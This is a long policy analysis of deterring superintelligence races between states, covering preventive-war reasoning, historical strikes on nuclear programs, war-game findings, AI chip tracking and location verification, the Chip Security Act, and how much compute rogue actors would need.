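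Suppose two states are in a dispute over something worth 100. One state has a 50 percent chance of winning a war now and expects that to fall to 10 percent after its rival gets superintelligence. If a war does 20 worth of damage to each side, fighting now is worth 30 to the weakening state. Fighting later would be worth −10, so its rival could then demand everything. A deal that gave the weakening state 40 and its rival 60 would be better for both than fighting now. But the rival could break the deal once it had superintelligence, so the weakening state might attack anyway.

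If the war were nuclear and each side's losses were 200, fighting now would be worth −150, far worse than giving up everything in dispute. The rival would face similar losses if it started a war later, which would limit how much it could demand. The argument for preventive war is therefore strongest for leaders who think that superintelligence will neutralize nuclear weapons, or that they can keep an attack limited.

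Fearon argues that if we assume AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, the logical response would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. Fearon thinks it makes more sense to start with what AGI would struggle to do.

Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion about ordinary warfare. It argues that even a perfect intelligence would face opponents who adapt and the usual obstacles to decisive victory in a major war, so the gains from getting AGI first are smaller than one might expect. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the earlier Perry World House volume, add that a state with a temporary lead would have less reason to do anything dramatic because it would be unsure how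 large the lead was or how long it would last.

These arguments reduce the risk of war only if leaders believe them. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential. The US government has limited influence over such claims, because AI companies have strong financial reasons to promise spectacular results.

### Stopping China's bomb

In the early 1960s, American leaders faced a choice much like the one MAIM describes. China was approaching its first nuclear test, and President Kennedy considered the prospect extremely dangerous. In July 1963 he had the diplomat Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, on ways to limit or prevent a Chinese nuclear capability, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

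American officials continued to study an attack after Kennedy's death. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued in 1964 that a small Chinese arsenal would not greatly change the military balance, since China would be unlikely to use it first against a much stronger opponent. On September 15, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, preferring to let China test a bomb, but they left open joint action with the Soviet Union. China tested its first bomb a month later.

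The United States had advantages that it would lack today: China had no nuclear weapons, American forces were overwhelmingly stronger, and Washington knew of important nuclear sites it could bomb. It still decided that the danger did not justify the attack. The comparison would favor MAIM more if leaders thought superintelligence was much more threatening than a small nuclear arsenal, or if they could stop it with a deniable cyberattack.

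The Soviet Union considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, after fighting broke out on its border with China. China by then had a small nuclear arsenal. That August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack. The Soviet Union never attacked, and China agreed to border talks that autumn. Many historians think Soviet threats helped persuade China to negotiate. This is some evidence that the threat of a preventive attack can lead to negotiations, but the talks concerned the border, and China kept its nuclear weapons.

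### Attacking Iraq's and Iran's programs

Governments have been more willing to attack countries without nuclear weapons, but the results suggest that an attack can stop a program without deterring the government from starting another. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger secret program, which international inspectors uncovered after the Gulf War of 1991. The bombing may have strengthened Iraq's desire for a weapon.

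Iran also continued its program through years of sabotage. Within days of the explosion at Natanz in April 2021, it began enriching uranium to 60 percent, its highest level until then and much closer to the roughly 90 percent normally used in weapons. Iran had other reasons to increase pressure on the United States, including talks about sanctions, but the attack clearly did not frighten it into stopping.

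The June 2025 strikes on Iran did not immediately lead to unlimited war. Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar after giving advance warning, and a ceasefire soon followed. This shows that governments can sometimes contain a conflict even after one side has bombed the other's most sensitive sites. But the ceasefire did not settle the dispute. By March 2026, the United States and Israel were bombing Iran again, and Iran was attacking data centers in neighboring countries.

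These cases show that some states will use force to stop a dangerous technology and that the target may keep trying. But none of them involved an attack on a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so they are much weaker evidence about whether China or the United States would dare to attack the other.

### How China might respond

Mueller suggests that China might not want to stop an American bid for superintelligence, though much of the debate assumes it would try. China could let American companies do the expensive early work, then steal or copy the results and put them to use more effectively. Sabotaging those companies would then hurt China as well. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the U.S. government could control an AGI built by a private American company.

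In CNAS' *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes considers four interpretations of China's approach to AGI and concludes that the truth is a messy combination of them. AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities, but it guides China's AI developers less strongly than it guides those in Silicon Valley, and that might never change. Stokes also argues that a country that built AGI would still have to find ways to turn it into wealth or military power.

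If that description is right, an American government could easily overestimate how eager China is to race and how much American progress alarms it. China might then be easier to deter than Washington expected, but also less likely to make the sabotage threats that MAIM depends on. These accounts of Chinese policy are mostly outsiders' interpretations, and Beijing has reason to keep any plans for attacking American AI projects secret.

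Official contacts could help a little. CNAS reports that the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Through such a channel, each side could learn what alarms the other, even if neither revealed its plans for a crisis.

### What players do in exercises

Researchers have asked people to act out crises because governments can't experiment with real ones. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes an exercise that typically has four teams, representing technology companies and governments such as those of China and the United States. The companies usually ended up racing each other. They emphasized safety when speaking to governments but often gave it less priority internally.

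In a game about AI competition, teams whose governments seemed to be falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The game's developers said they had grown more concerned about this over time. MAIM predicts this behavior, but the danger of an attack did not prevent the race in those games. The developers also found that interrupting chip supplies slowed AI progress without stopping it and made the situation less stable.

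RAND has used exercises to study how American officials might respond to a rival's breakthrough. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on one scenario, "Two Moonshots," from a series set the day after AGI is developed. Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed that the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing some of the government's usual procedures.

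The procedures those participants wanted to bypass give officials time to question intelligence and consider a rival's likely reaction. A government that believes it has little time could therefore be more willing to act and less likely to notice a mistake. The exercise can't show how often real officials would behave this way, but the connection between the participants' beliefs and their advice is plausible.

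In the exercises that Abecassis observed, by contrast, the American and Chinese players sabotaged each other while both continued their projects. The differences may reflect the players or the rules as much as the subject. In the War on the Rocks article *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) explain why war games make poor experiments. Organizers can usually run a game only a few times, and they can't control for every player's background or state of mind. Games also encourage players to act, whereas real leaders often prefer to wait.

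That bias toward action is a particular problem when studying deterrence, because when deterrence succeeds, nothing happens. Players who hold back all afternoon may feel there was little point in attending, so games might exaggerate the chance of sabotage and war. Games may also leave out pressures that would make a real crisis worse, such as public anger after an attack.

League and Dawson have used AI models as players in a game between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. AI players make it much easier to repeat a game and change one condition at a time. But the results may reveal more about the models than about presidents and generals, who have different fears and much more to lose.

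CNAS recommends that the United States conduct an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Including Chinese participants would make the exercise more useful for testing MAIM, since American officials playing China would probably share some of the assumptions being tested. The exercise could compare a clear red line with a vague one, or vary how reliably sabotage worked, and record how often players attacked or held back.

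## How AI chips can be tracked

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect threats of sabotage to deter rogue actors such as terrorists, so they want to keep AI chips away from these actors. They want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium and to know where each one is. A government can track chips through paperwork and inspections or through features in the chips.

### Licenses and a chip register

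*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes tracking high-end AI chips from the point of sale. The seller would apply for a license that identifies the chips, the buyer and any later transfers the buyer intends. Companies with a good record could skip the license if they notified the authorities whenever they resold or moved a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, already issues licenses, so the plan would not need a new agency.

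These records would be most useful in a central register of each chip's serial number, owner and approved location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends that BIS create one. BIS's current filings show how many chips a company has shipped to a customer over time, but not how many the customer still has. Some foreign data centers that BIS has approved in advance must keep inventories and report twice a year, but most chip owners do not have to.

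A chip may change hands several times before it is used. Nvidia sells some chips directly to users and others to server builders such as Dell and Super Micro. The server builders may sell to a distributor, which sells to one of many small resellers around the world. Under American law, Nvidia is not responsible for what a reseller does unless it knew about the reseller's plans or ignored warning signs. Foreign resellers are liable too, but BIS can rarely examine their records without help from their governments.

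Resale notices depend on the seller's honesty, and a smuggler is unlikely to send one. An auditor can pick some chips at random and compare the invoices, shipping records and warehouse logs for each. This will catch careless sellers but not a consistent set of forgeries, and Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks low on effectiveness. Exporters can also check who owns a buyer, which helps expose front companies before the sale but doesn't show what happens to the chips afterward.

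Even an imperfect register makes other checks possible, because inspectors need to know which chips belong at a site to tell which are missing.

### Visits and recalls

In an end-use check, officials visit the buyer's data center, read the serial numbers on a sample of chips and compare them with the register. A match is strong evidence that the chips were there that day. These visits are slow and expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for risky exports and for cases where another check has found something odd.

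Smugglers can deceive on-site inspectors with fake equipment. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. Inspectors can guard against this by checking that the equipment runs. A working chip can also prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it, which is much harder to copy than a sticker.

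Instead of visiting the data center, inspectors could ask the owner to send in specific chips, chosen at random, within a day or two. The owner would ship them to an American embassy or trade office, where staff would check them and send them back. Data centers already remove chips fairly often. In one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips, engineers physically replaced about 0.45 percent a year.

Recalls are more likely to expose large diversions than small ones. If an owner has diverted a fraction *f* of its chips and BIS asks for *n* of them, the chance that at least one request exposes the diversion is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With a tenth of the chips missing, 30 requests have a 96 percent chance of exposing the diversion. With one in a hundred missing, the chance falls to 26 percent, and BIS would need about 300 requests to reach 95 percent. The calculation assumes that the owner can't retrieve a missing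 chip before the deadline and that embassy staff would recognize a replica.

### Tamper-evident cameras

Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest cameras that continuously confirm that declared chips are still in place. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material this way, using cameras in tamper-evident containers. Each data-center camera could sign its footage with its own secret key, so that viewers would know which camera recorded it. The data center's owner would have to allow the cameras, and someone would have to review the footage.

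Cameras can show that nobody has removed a rack of servers, but not that the servers contain the right chips, so inspectors would need to check the contents first. Avellar and Grunewald worry most that AI could replace a live feed with a convincing fake. They suggest placing each camera in view of another, asking staff to do something unexpected during a session, and adding laser scanners that detect movement around the equipment. Data centers can't buy IAEA-grade cameras, though some commercial models have some of the same protection.

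Cameras, however good, can monitor only the chips that somebody has already reported. The IAEA's early inspections had a similar limit because they concentrated on the facilities that governments declared, which helped Iraq hide a nuclear weapons program in the 1980s.

### Proof of destruction

An owner could try to remove a chip from the register by falsely claiming it had broken. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose that officials verify the disposal of broken and obsolete chips, much as they do with chemical weapons and nuclear material. An inspector would confirm the chip's identity and watch its destruction.

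An inspector may not be able to identify a broken chip electronically and might have to rely on markings that someone could have moved from another chip. Failure rates offer a rough check on how many chips an owner claims have broken. At a failure rate of 0.45 percent a year, an owner of 100,000 chips would scrap about 450 for faults, so a claim of 5,000 would deserve an investigation. The check is less useful when a data center replaces a whole generation of hardware at once, which is also when the largest number of used chips come onto the market.

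### Measuring distance by delay

Inspectors can't check every site, so researchers have looked for ways a chip could prove its own location. Satellite positioning is accurate to within meters in good conditions, but its signals are weak inside data centers and easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), favors measuring how long a signal takes to travel between the chip and a landmark, which is a trusted server at a known location.

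The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs it with its secret key and returns it, which proves that this particular chip answered and that the answer is new. The landmark then measures the round trip. If it took *t* milliseconds, the signal spent at most *t* ÷ 2 traveling each way, so the chip's greatest possible distance *D* from the landmark is

*D* = *v* × *t* ÷ 2

where *v* is the signal's speed. Light covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in optical fiber. A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 kilometers of the landmark at the speed of light, and within about 1,000 kilometers if the signal went by fiber.

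Only the 1,500-kilometer limit is certain, because part of the route might use radio, which is faster than fiber. Congestion, detours and the time the chip takes to sign its answer lengthen the round trip and make the chip look farther away. But no signal travels faster than light, so a chip outside the limit can't answer soon enough to appear inside it. An owner can make the chip's location less certain by delaying the answer, but can't use the delay to prove that the chip is in a permitted country.

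For export controls, a landmark often needs to show only that a chip is not in a forbidden country. This is easy over long distances and hard near a border:

| Landmark | Nearby restricted place | Distance | Slowest round trip that rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan, China | about 2,000 km | 13 ms |
| Seoul | Qingdao, China | about 600 km | 4 ms |
| Gdansk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | about 100 km | 0.7 ms |

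A chip that is where it is declared to be will sometimes reply too slowly to pass a location check. IAPS tested the speed-of-light limit on real network timings and thought such failures might occur more than half the time. Internet traffic can take roundabout routes. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai was about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. Under the speed-of-light limit, a reply that slow would be consistent with a chip anywhere on Earth. A slow reply is therefore a reason to measure again, and perhaps to send an inspector, but is not evidence of smuggling.

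### Combining several landmarks

One landmark gives a circle on the map, and the chip could be anywhere inside it. A second landmark gives another circle, and the chip must be where the two overlap. Suppose landmarks A and B are 2,000 kilometers apart, and C is about 1,560 kilometers from A and 1,280 from B. On a flat map, three replies would narrow the area as follows:

| Reply added | Greatest distance from that landmark | Area where the chip could be |
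|---|---|---|
| A, in 10 ms | 1,500 km | 7.1 million km² |
| B, in 8 ms | 1,200 km | 0.86 million km² |
| C, in 6 ms | 900 km | about 0.35 million km² |

The remaining area is roughly the size of Germany. Adding a landmark close to the chip would reduce it much further, so coverage matters more than the total number of landmarks.

Operators can improve on these limits by measuring how fast signals normally travel in a region. An unsigned guide that shares the IAPS title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes a system in which landmarks regularly time signals to each other and use the results to convert delays into distances. Each landmark would test a chip about 20 times and keep the fastest result. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a related method that calculates how likely the chip is to be in each place.

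Estimating a chip's location from normal network timings gives a smaller area than the speed-of-light limit, but weaker proof. An owner with an unusually fast private connection could send responses faster than the normal timings predict, though not faster than light. Delays that affect some landmarks more than others can also shift the estimate, but the chip will still be within the speed-of-light limit. IAPS cites an experiment in which added delays moved a computer's estimated location by up to 1,000 kilometers and escaped detection 74 percent of the time. A regulator should use the estimate to choose where to investigate and the speed-of-light limit when it needs proof.

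### Accuracy in tests

Published tests suggest that the method can usually identify which country a computer is in, but not which building. According to the unsigned guide, researchers located computers in Europe to within about 100 kilometers using 80 landmarks, and others achieved similar accuracy in the United States using 450 landmarks. Those tests used ordinary computers on cooperative networks, so they don't show how well the method would work against a smuggler.

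In tests reported in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), researchers used 167 landmarks to place an older Nvidia chip, the V100, within 270 kilometers of its declared site and to reject all 11 false locations they tried. They placed a newer B200 within 44 kilometers. Either result would be enough to distinguish Singapore from China, but only the second could distinguish Gdansk from Kaliningrad.

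Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that location verification can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). With that margin of error, a government could not tell which of two data centers in the same city held a chip.

Location verification would cost little. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware (the basic software that controls the hardware) would cost under $1 million and a network of landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* says fewer than 500 landmarks could provide good accuracy worldwide, and Nvidia could add the feature with a firmware update.

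### How location checks fail

The method depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. If someone extracted the key, another computer in a permitted country could answer in the chip's place. The researchers who tested the V100 propose also identifying the chip by its signal timing. Signals take slightly different times to cross different parts of a chip, and the pattern varies from one chip to the next. Dishonest landmarks would be another problem. IAPS cites a study in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift the estimated location by about 700 kilometers. Some newer designs can tolerate a limited number of dishonest landmarks.

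A chip can't report its location while it is in a shipping crate. Most smuggling probably takes place before installation, so the first sign of it might be that a chip never reports. A missing report is suspicious only if a register shows when the chip should have started reporting. Some legitimate owners, such as military laboratories, also keep their computers off the internet, so their chips would need to be inspected instead.

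Confirming a chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. If a company in a restricted country rents it over the internet, the chip will still pass every location check.

A register of approved locations makes false claims much harder, because the owner must consistently match one approved location rather than just appear to be outside a forbidden country. IAPS thinks combining a register with location checks would probably make large-scale deception impractical for most non-government groups. It expects that a capable state could still deceive the system, though at some cost and with some risk of a mistake that exposes the deception.

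### Licenses inside the chip

Hendrycks and colleagues propose letting chips act on what they detect. A chip could run only while it held a current license, a short file signed with an authority's secret key. It would check the signature, the expiry date and perhaps its own location, and would stop or slow down if any was wrong. The owner could load the file by hand, so the chip would not need a permanent internet connection. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* calls this offline licensing.

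A valid license proves that the authority approved the chip recently, but not that the owner is using it as promised. The main benefit is that a stolen chip becomes useless when its license runs out. With 30-day licenses, a thief who took a chip at a random moment would get about 15 days of use on average. With weekly licenses, that would fall to three or four days.

Short licenses make honest owners more dependent on the authority that issues them. If its servers failed for two days and nobody had renewed early, about 7 percent of chips on 30-day licenses would stop working, compared with 29 percent of those on 7-day licenses. Theft of the signing key would be worse, because the thief could approve any chip.

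The chip also has to track the date and block any return to older firmware that lacks the check. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Nvidia's H100 seems to have some protection against restoring old firmware, but probably not enough, and secure protection might require new chips. If it does, the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten counted would be outside the system until their owners replaced them.

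### Limits on networking and signs of tampering

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose that each chip connect only to others on an approved list, so that a smuggler who collected chips from many sources could not combine them into a cluster big enough to train a frontier model. A manufacturer could sell chips in fixed sets or limit how fast chips communicate outside their set.

These restrictions make a stolen chip less useful to the thief, provided that the thief can't replace the firmware, but they don't show where the chip is. They also do little to stop an owner from diverting a complete set of chips or running a finished model that fits on a few. As developers learn to train models with less communication between machines, the limits would have to become stricter, and ordinary customers would notice them more. Any customer who replaced a faulty chip or expanded a data center would need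 a new approval.

Chips could also carry seals that show whether someone has opened them, and motion sensors that raise an alarm if a supposedly installed chip travels a long way. A broken seal is good evidence of interference, but a skilled attacker may be able to interfere with a chip without disturbing its seal. Motion alarms would also go off when an owner legitimately moved its equipment, unless the owner had given notice first.

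Physical protection matters most for the secret key, because location checks and licenses both rely on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a strongly protected processor that would keep the key safe and enforce rules on the chip. This would make location checks more trustworthy, but only on new hardware.

### The Chip Security Act

As of December 5, 2026, no American law required exported AI chips to be trackable, but Congress was close to passing one. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. Congressional leaders planned to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress had passed every year for more than half a century.

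Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the plan the last approval it needed before the final text on December 3, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress expected to release that text within days. One of the other two bills would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.

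The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that this need not be a location signal. The department could choose among several options, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman objects that owners can prepare for predictable audits, and that a year is a long time given how fast AI is advancing. The department could address both objections by making surprise visits and acting before the deadline.

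Companies disagree in public about whether chip tracking is practical. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not comment on Foster's account, but its products support his claim.

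### What Nvidia has built and what BIS can check

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool customers can use to monitor the condition of their chips and verify each chip's identity and location. On November 30, 2026, the company said it would require the tool at cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia will also keep visiting customers to check that products have not moved.

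The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5 percent of those Koopmanschap and Barten counted worldwide. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start, which chips it will cover or what will happen to companies that refuse. The tool relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Nvidia also has a financial interest in continuing to sell chips, so a regulator would want to test the results independently.

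Independent testing will be difficult for BIS. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald think even this would leave it short of resources. The money would also have to cover export controls on many products besides AI chips. A landmark network would cost less than 3 percent of that budget, but people would still have to investigate the chips that failed the test.

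No system for accrediting private auditors exists yet, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest letting BIS accredit them. Private auditors could visit far more sites than BIS can. But if exporters chose and paid the auditors, the auditors might hesitate to report a good customer, so BIS would need to repeat some of their checks.

### Backdoors and off-switches

In 2025, Nvidia argued publicly against building backdoors (hidden ways into a system) or kill switches (ways to disable a chip remotely) into its chips. Critics also fear unintended flaws. Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China* reports concerns that tracking would raise costs and give hackers something new to attack. In an earlier case, the US government promoted the Clipper chip in the 1990s as a way to encrypt calls while keeping a spare key for investigators. A researcher found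 a serious flaw in it, and few people bought it.

Location checks require much less access than the Clipper chip did. The chip only has to sign a random number sent by a landmark, which doesn't need to see the owner's data or give the chip any commands. Engineers can publish the software for outsiders to inspect. Some risk remains because any new function can contain an error, but recent AI chips already have the identity feature for their customers' own security.

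Whether the objection to a foreign off-switch applies depends on the proposal. Supporters of the Chip Security Act say its text states that it requires neither a kill switch nor geofencing, which would disable a chip outside an approved area. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, do want chips to shut down or lose functions if they cross a forbidden border. A hospital or bank abroad could reasonably worry that a future American government would refuse to renew its license during a trade dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the feature to disabling a stolen iPhone, but a foreign government, rather than the owner, would decide when to disable a chip.

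A government could avoid most of this problem by using location checks only to guide inspectors, but then it couldn't make stolen chips useless.

### Privacy and lost sales

Companies may not want competitors or governments to know where they keep their chips. The method's inaccuracy helps protect this information, since a result that covers a whole region reveals little about a particular site. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a more private version, in which the chip contacts a landmark without identifying itself, works out its own position and reports only that it is in a permitted area. This version requires more trust in the chip. A central register is harder to keep private, because it would list owners and approved locations, which would be very useful to a foreign spy.

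Extra checks could also slow sales. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that honest buyers there already faced another layer of compliance under new American rules. But Rudometkin said the company would gladly use Fleet Intelligence if it helped those buyers get approval. IAPS makes the same case for tracking, arguing that a government has less reason to restrict sales to whole countries if it can check individual chips.

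### China's complaints

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features but published no technical evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia denied there was one. A year later Beijing objected to the three measures in the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

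Outside inspection of the code could answer some of the technical concerns but would not settle the political dispute, because the American bills are openly meant to keep advanced chips out of China. Beijing also has an interest in persuading Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, so it might repeat the accusation even if Nvidia's chips were secure.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that China will guard its own chips if the United States guards American ones, since neither country benefits if terrorists obtain them. Each country could keep its own register without giving the other access. But if buyers switch to Huawei because they suspect American chips are tracked, more of the world's AI chips will be outside any American register, and their security will depend on controls that China chooses.

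## Whether chip tracking keeps dangerous AI from rogue actors

Even a complete register of large chip purchases would do little to stop a terrorist group that needed only a few dozen chips. The value of tracking therefore depends on what rogue actors want to do with AI and how many chips that takes.

Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM needs chip controls too, because deterrence works only on opponents who weigh what they could lose. A great power has data centers and cities to lose, but a terrorist group may have neither, and some groups would welcome retaliation. They also think an understanding between great powers about escalation would achieve little if a rogue regime acquired a large stock of chips.

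### Chips and enriched uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips with enriched uranium. They note that both are hard to make, and that more compute makes a model more capable, much as more fissile material can make a bomb more powerful. They also credit export controls with helping to keep nuclear, chemical and biological catastrophes rare.

| | Highly enriched uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
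| Scarcity | Few countries can make it | Few companies can make them, but millions are in use |
| Detectability | Weak radiation, which shielding can hide | Heat and power use, which reveal only large clusters |
| Shelf life | Hundreds of millions of years | Several years of commercial use, often longer |
| Civilian use | Small, mainly research reactors and medical isotopes | Enormous |
| Quantity needed | About 25 kg of uranium-235 for a bomb | From a few dozen chips to more than 100,000 |

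The comparison between AI chips and weapons-grade uranium is strongest on scarcity. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that its share could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 without foreign memory chips. If China's leading chip designer has this much trouble, no terrorist group will make its own chips. But governments have guarded weapons-grade uranium from the start, whereas companies have already put about 20 million frontier AI chips into commercial buildings around the world.

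Small quantities of chips or uranium are hard to find once someone has hidden them. Unlike uranium, a working chip can prove its identity with a secret key, but this helps only while the owner keeps the chip connected.

A stolen chip still works after it becomes obsolete, so its limited shelf life is a weaker argument for chip controls than it seems. The chip may even become more dangerous with age, because developers keep finding ways to get more capable models out of the same hardware.

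Civilian use makes AI chips much harder to control than uranium. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5 percent or less, which cannot be used in a bomb, so governments can restrict highly enriched uranium with little effect on the public. AI chips have no harmless grade, since the same chips that run a hospital's software could also run a hacker's.

A bomb also requires a rough minimum amount of uranium, whereas a few more chips just make a model somewhat faster or run a few more copies of it. And while a bomb uses up its uranium, anyone who has a trained model can copy it for almost nothing. In this respect, chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and model weights are more like the enriched uranium. A group that downloads the weights benefits from compute that somebody else paid for.

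### Training a model and running one

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. According to Local Model Watch's *MiniMax-M4* (2026), the Chinese company MiniMax announced one in December that has 2.74 trillion weights and uses 66 billion of them for each token. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is about the same size, with 2.8 trillion weights (Tunguz 2026).

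Memory largely determines how many chips it takes to run such a model. If its weights are compressed to four bits each, as is common, M4 needs 1.37 terabytes. Another 20 percent for working memory brings that to 1.64 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the model would need 21 of them. Servers usually hold eight, so running it would take three servers, or 24 chips.

Training takes far more. A standard rule of thumb is six operations per active weight per token of training text. Assuming MiniMax used 30 trillion tokens, training M4 took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. One H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 6.8 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days.

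| Task | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| Run M4 with four bits per weight | 24 |
| Run M4 with eight bits per weight | 48 |
| Train a model like M4 in 100 days | about 1,700 |
| Perform a training run of 10²⁷ operations in 100 days | about 146,000 |

The figure of 1,700 covers only one successful run. Experiments, failed attempts and reinforcement learning could raise it several times over, and the developer would need skilled engineers as well as chips. Tracking could be a real obstacle to a small hostile state trying to train its own model. It might help most with clusters of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 chips, which are large enough to leave a noticeable gap in sales records but hard to recognize in satellite images.

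Someone who only wants to run M4 faces much lower barriers. Three servers would draw about 30 kilowatts, less than a third of the power of the container-sized site that satellites can't reliably find. In the smuggling cases listed in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), H100s cost about $25,000 each, and resellers may charge one and a half to two times as much. At those prices, the 24 chips might cost $900,000 to $1.2 million on the black market. Most individuals couldn't afford that, but a well-funded terrorist group could, and North Korea could easily.

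Random inspections would probably miss small diversions. If a company with 10,000 chips diverted 24, officials would have to recall about 1,200 chips for inspection to have a 95 percent chance of noticing.

Three servers could also run dozens of copies of M4. The model needs about 132 billion operations to process a token, so even at 1 percent of their peak speed, the servers' 24 H100s could produce about 3,600 tokens a second. A group that wanted to attack thousands of computer networks at once would benefit from many more chips, so controls could limit the size of its campaign. Controls would be less useful against a group that wanted advice on making a pathogen, since one copy might be enough and the remaining work would be in a laboratory.

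### How soon dangerous abilities spread

The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024, from language models released between 2012 and 2023, that it halved about every eight months (range 5 to 14). At that rate, the run that now takes 146,000 H100s would take about 18,000 in two years and 2,300 in four. The rate may have changed since the estimate was made, but even a halving time of 14 months would cut the requirement to about 45,000 chips in two years.

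A rogue actor does not have to wait for training to become cheap if a company publishes the weights of an equally capable model first. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general capabilities index. The gap is longer for cyberattack skills, at six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

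These are averages across many tests, and an open model might trail further behind in a particular dangerous skill. Still, going by these averages, when a closed model first gains an alarming ability, governments may have only about half a year before anyone can download a similar model.

The newest open models need more hardware to run than earlier ones. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, had 671 billion weights and would fit on one server of eight H100s with the same compression, while M4 needs three such servers. If developers kept making their best models larger, chip controls would become a little more useful against people who wanted the latest model, but not against those content with last year's.

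Hendrycks and colleagues also rely on safeguards that would make AI services refuse dangerous requests, except from customers, such as virologists, who have proved who they are and why they need help. Users can strip such safeguards out of an open-weight model, and no company can check who those users are. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. The ban matters more than chip tracking for stopping a small group, because nobody can recall the weights once they are public.

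### The smuggling evidence

Smugglers have already moved large numbers of AI chips past American controls. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about 3 percent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

Epoch combined two methods. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said smugglers had diverted, about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It then discounted doubtful allegations and assumed that investigators had detected roughly a quarter of the smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's gray market by the amount each seemed to sell, which gave about 700,000.

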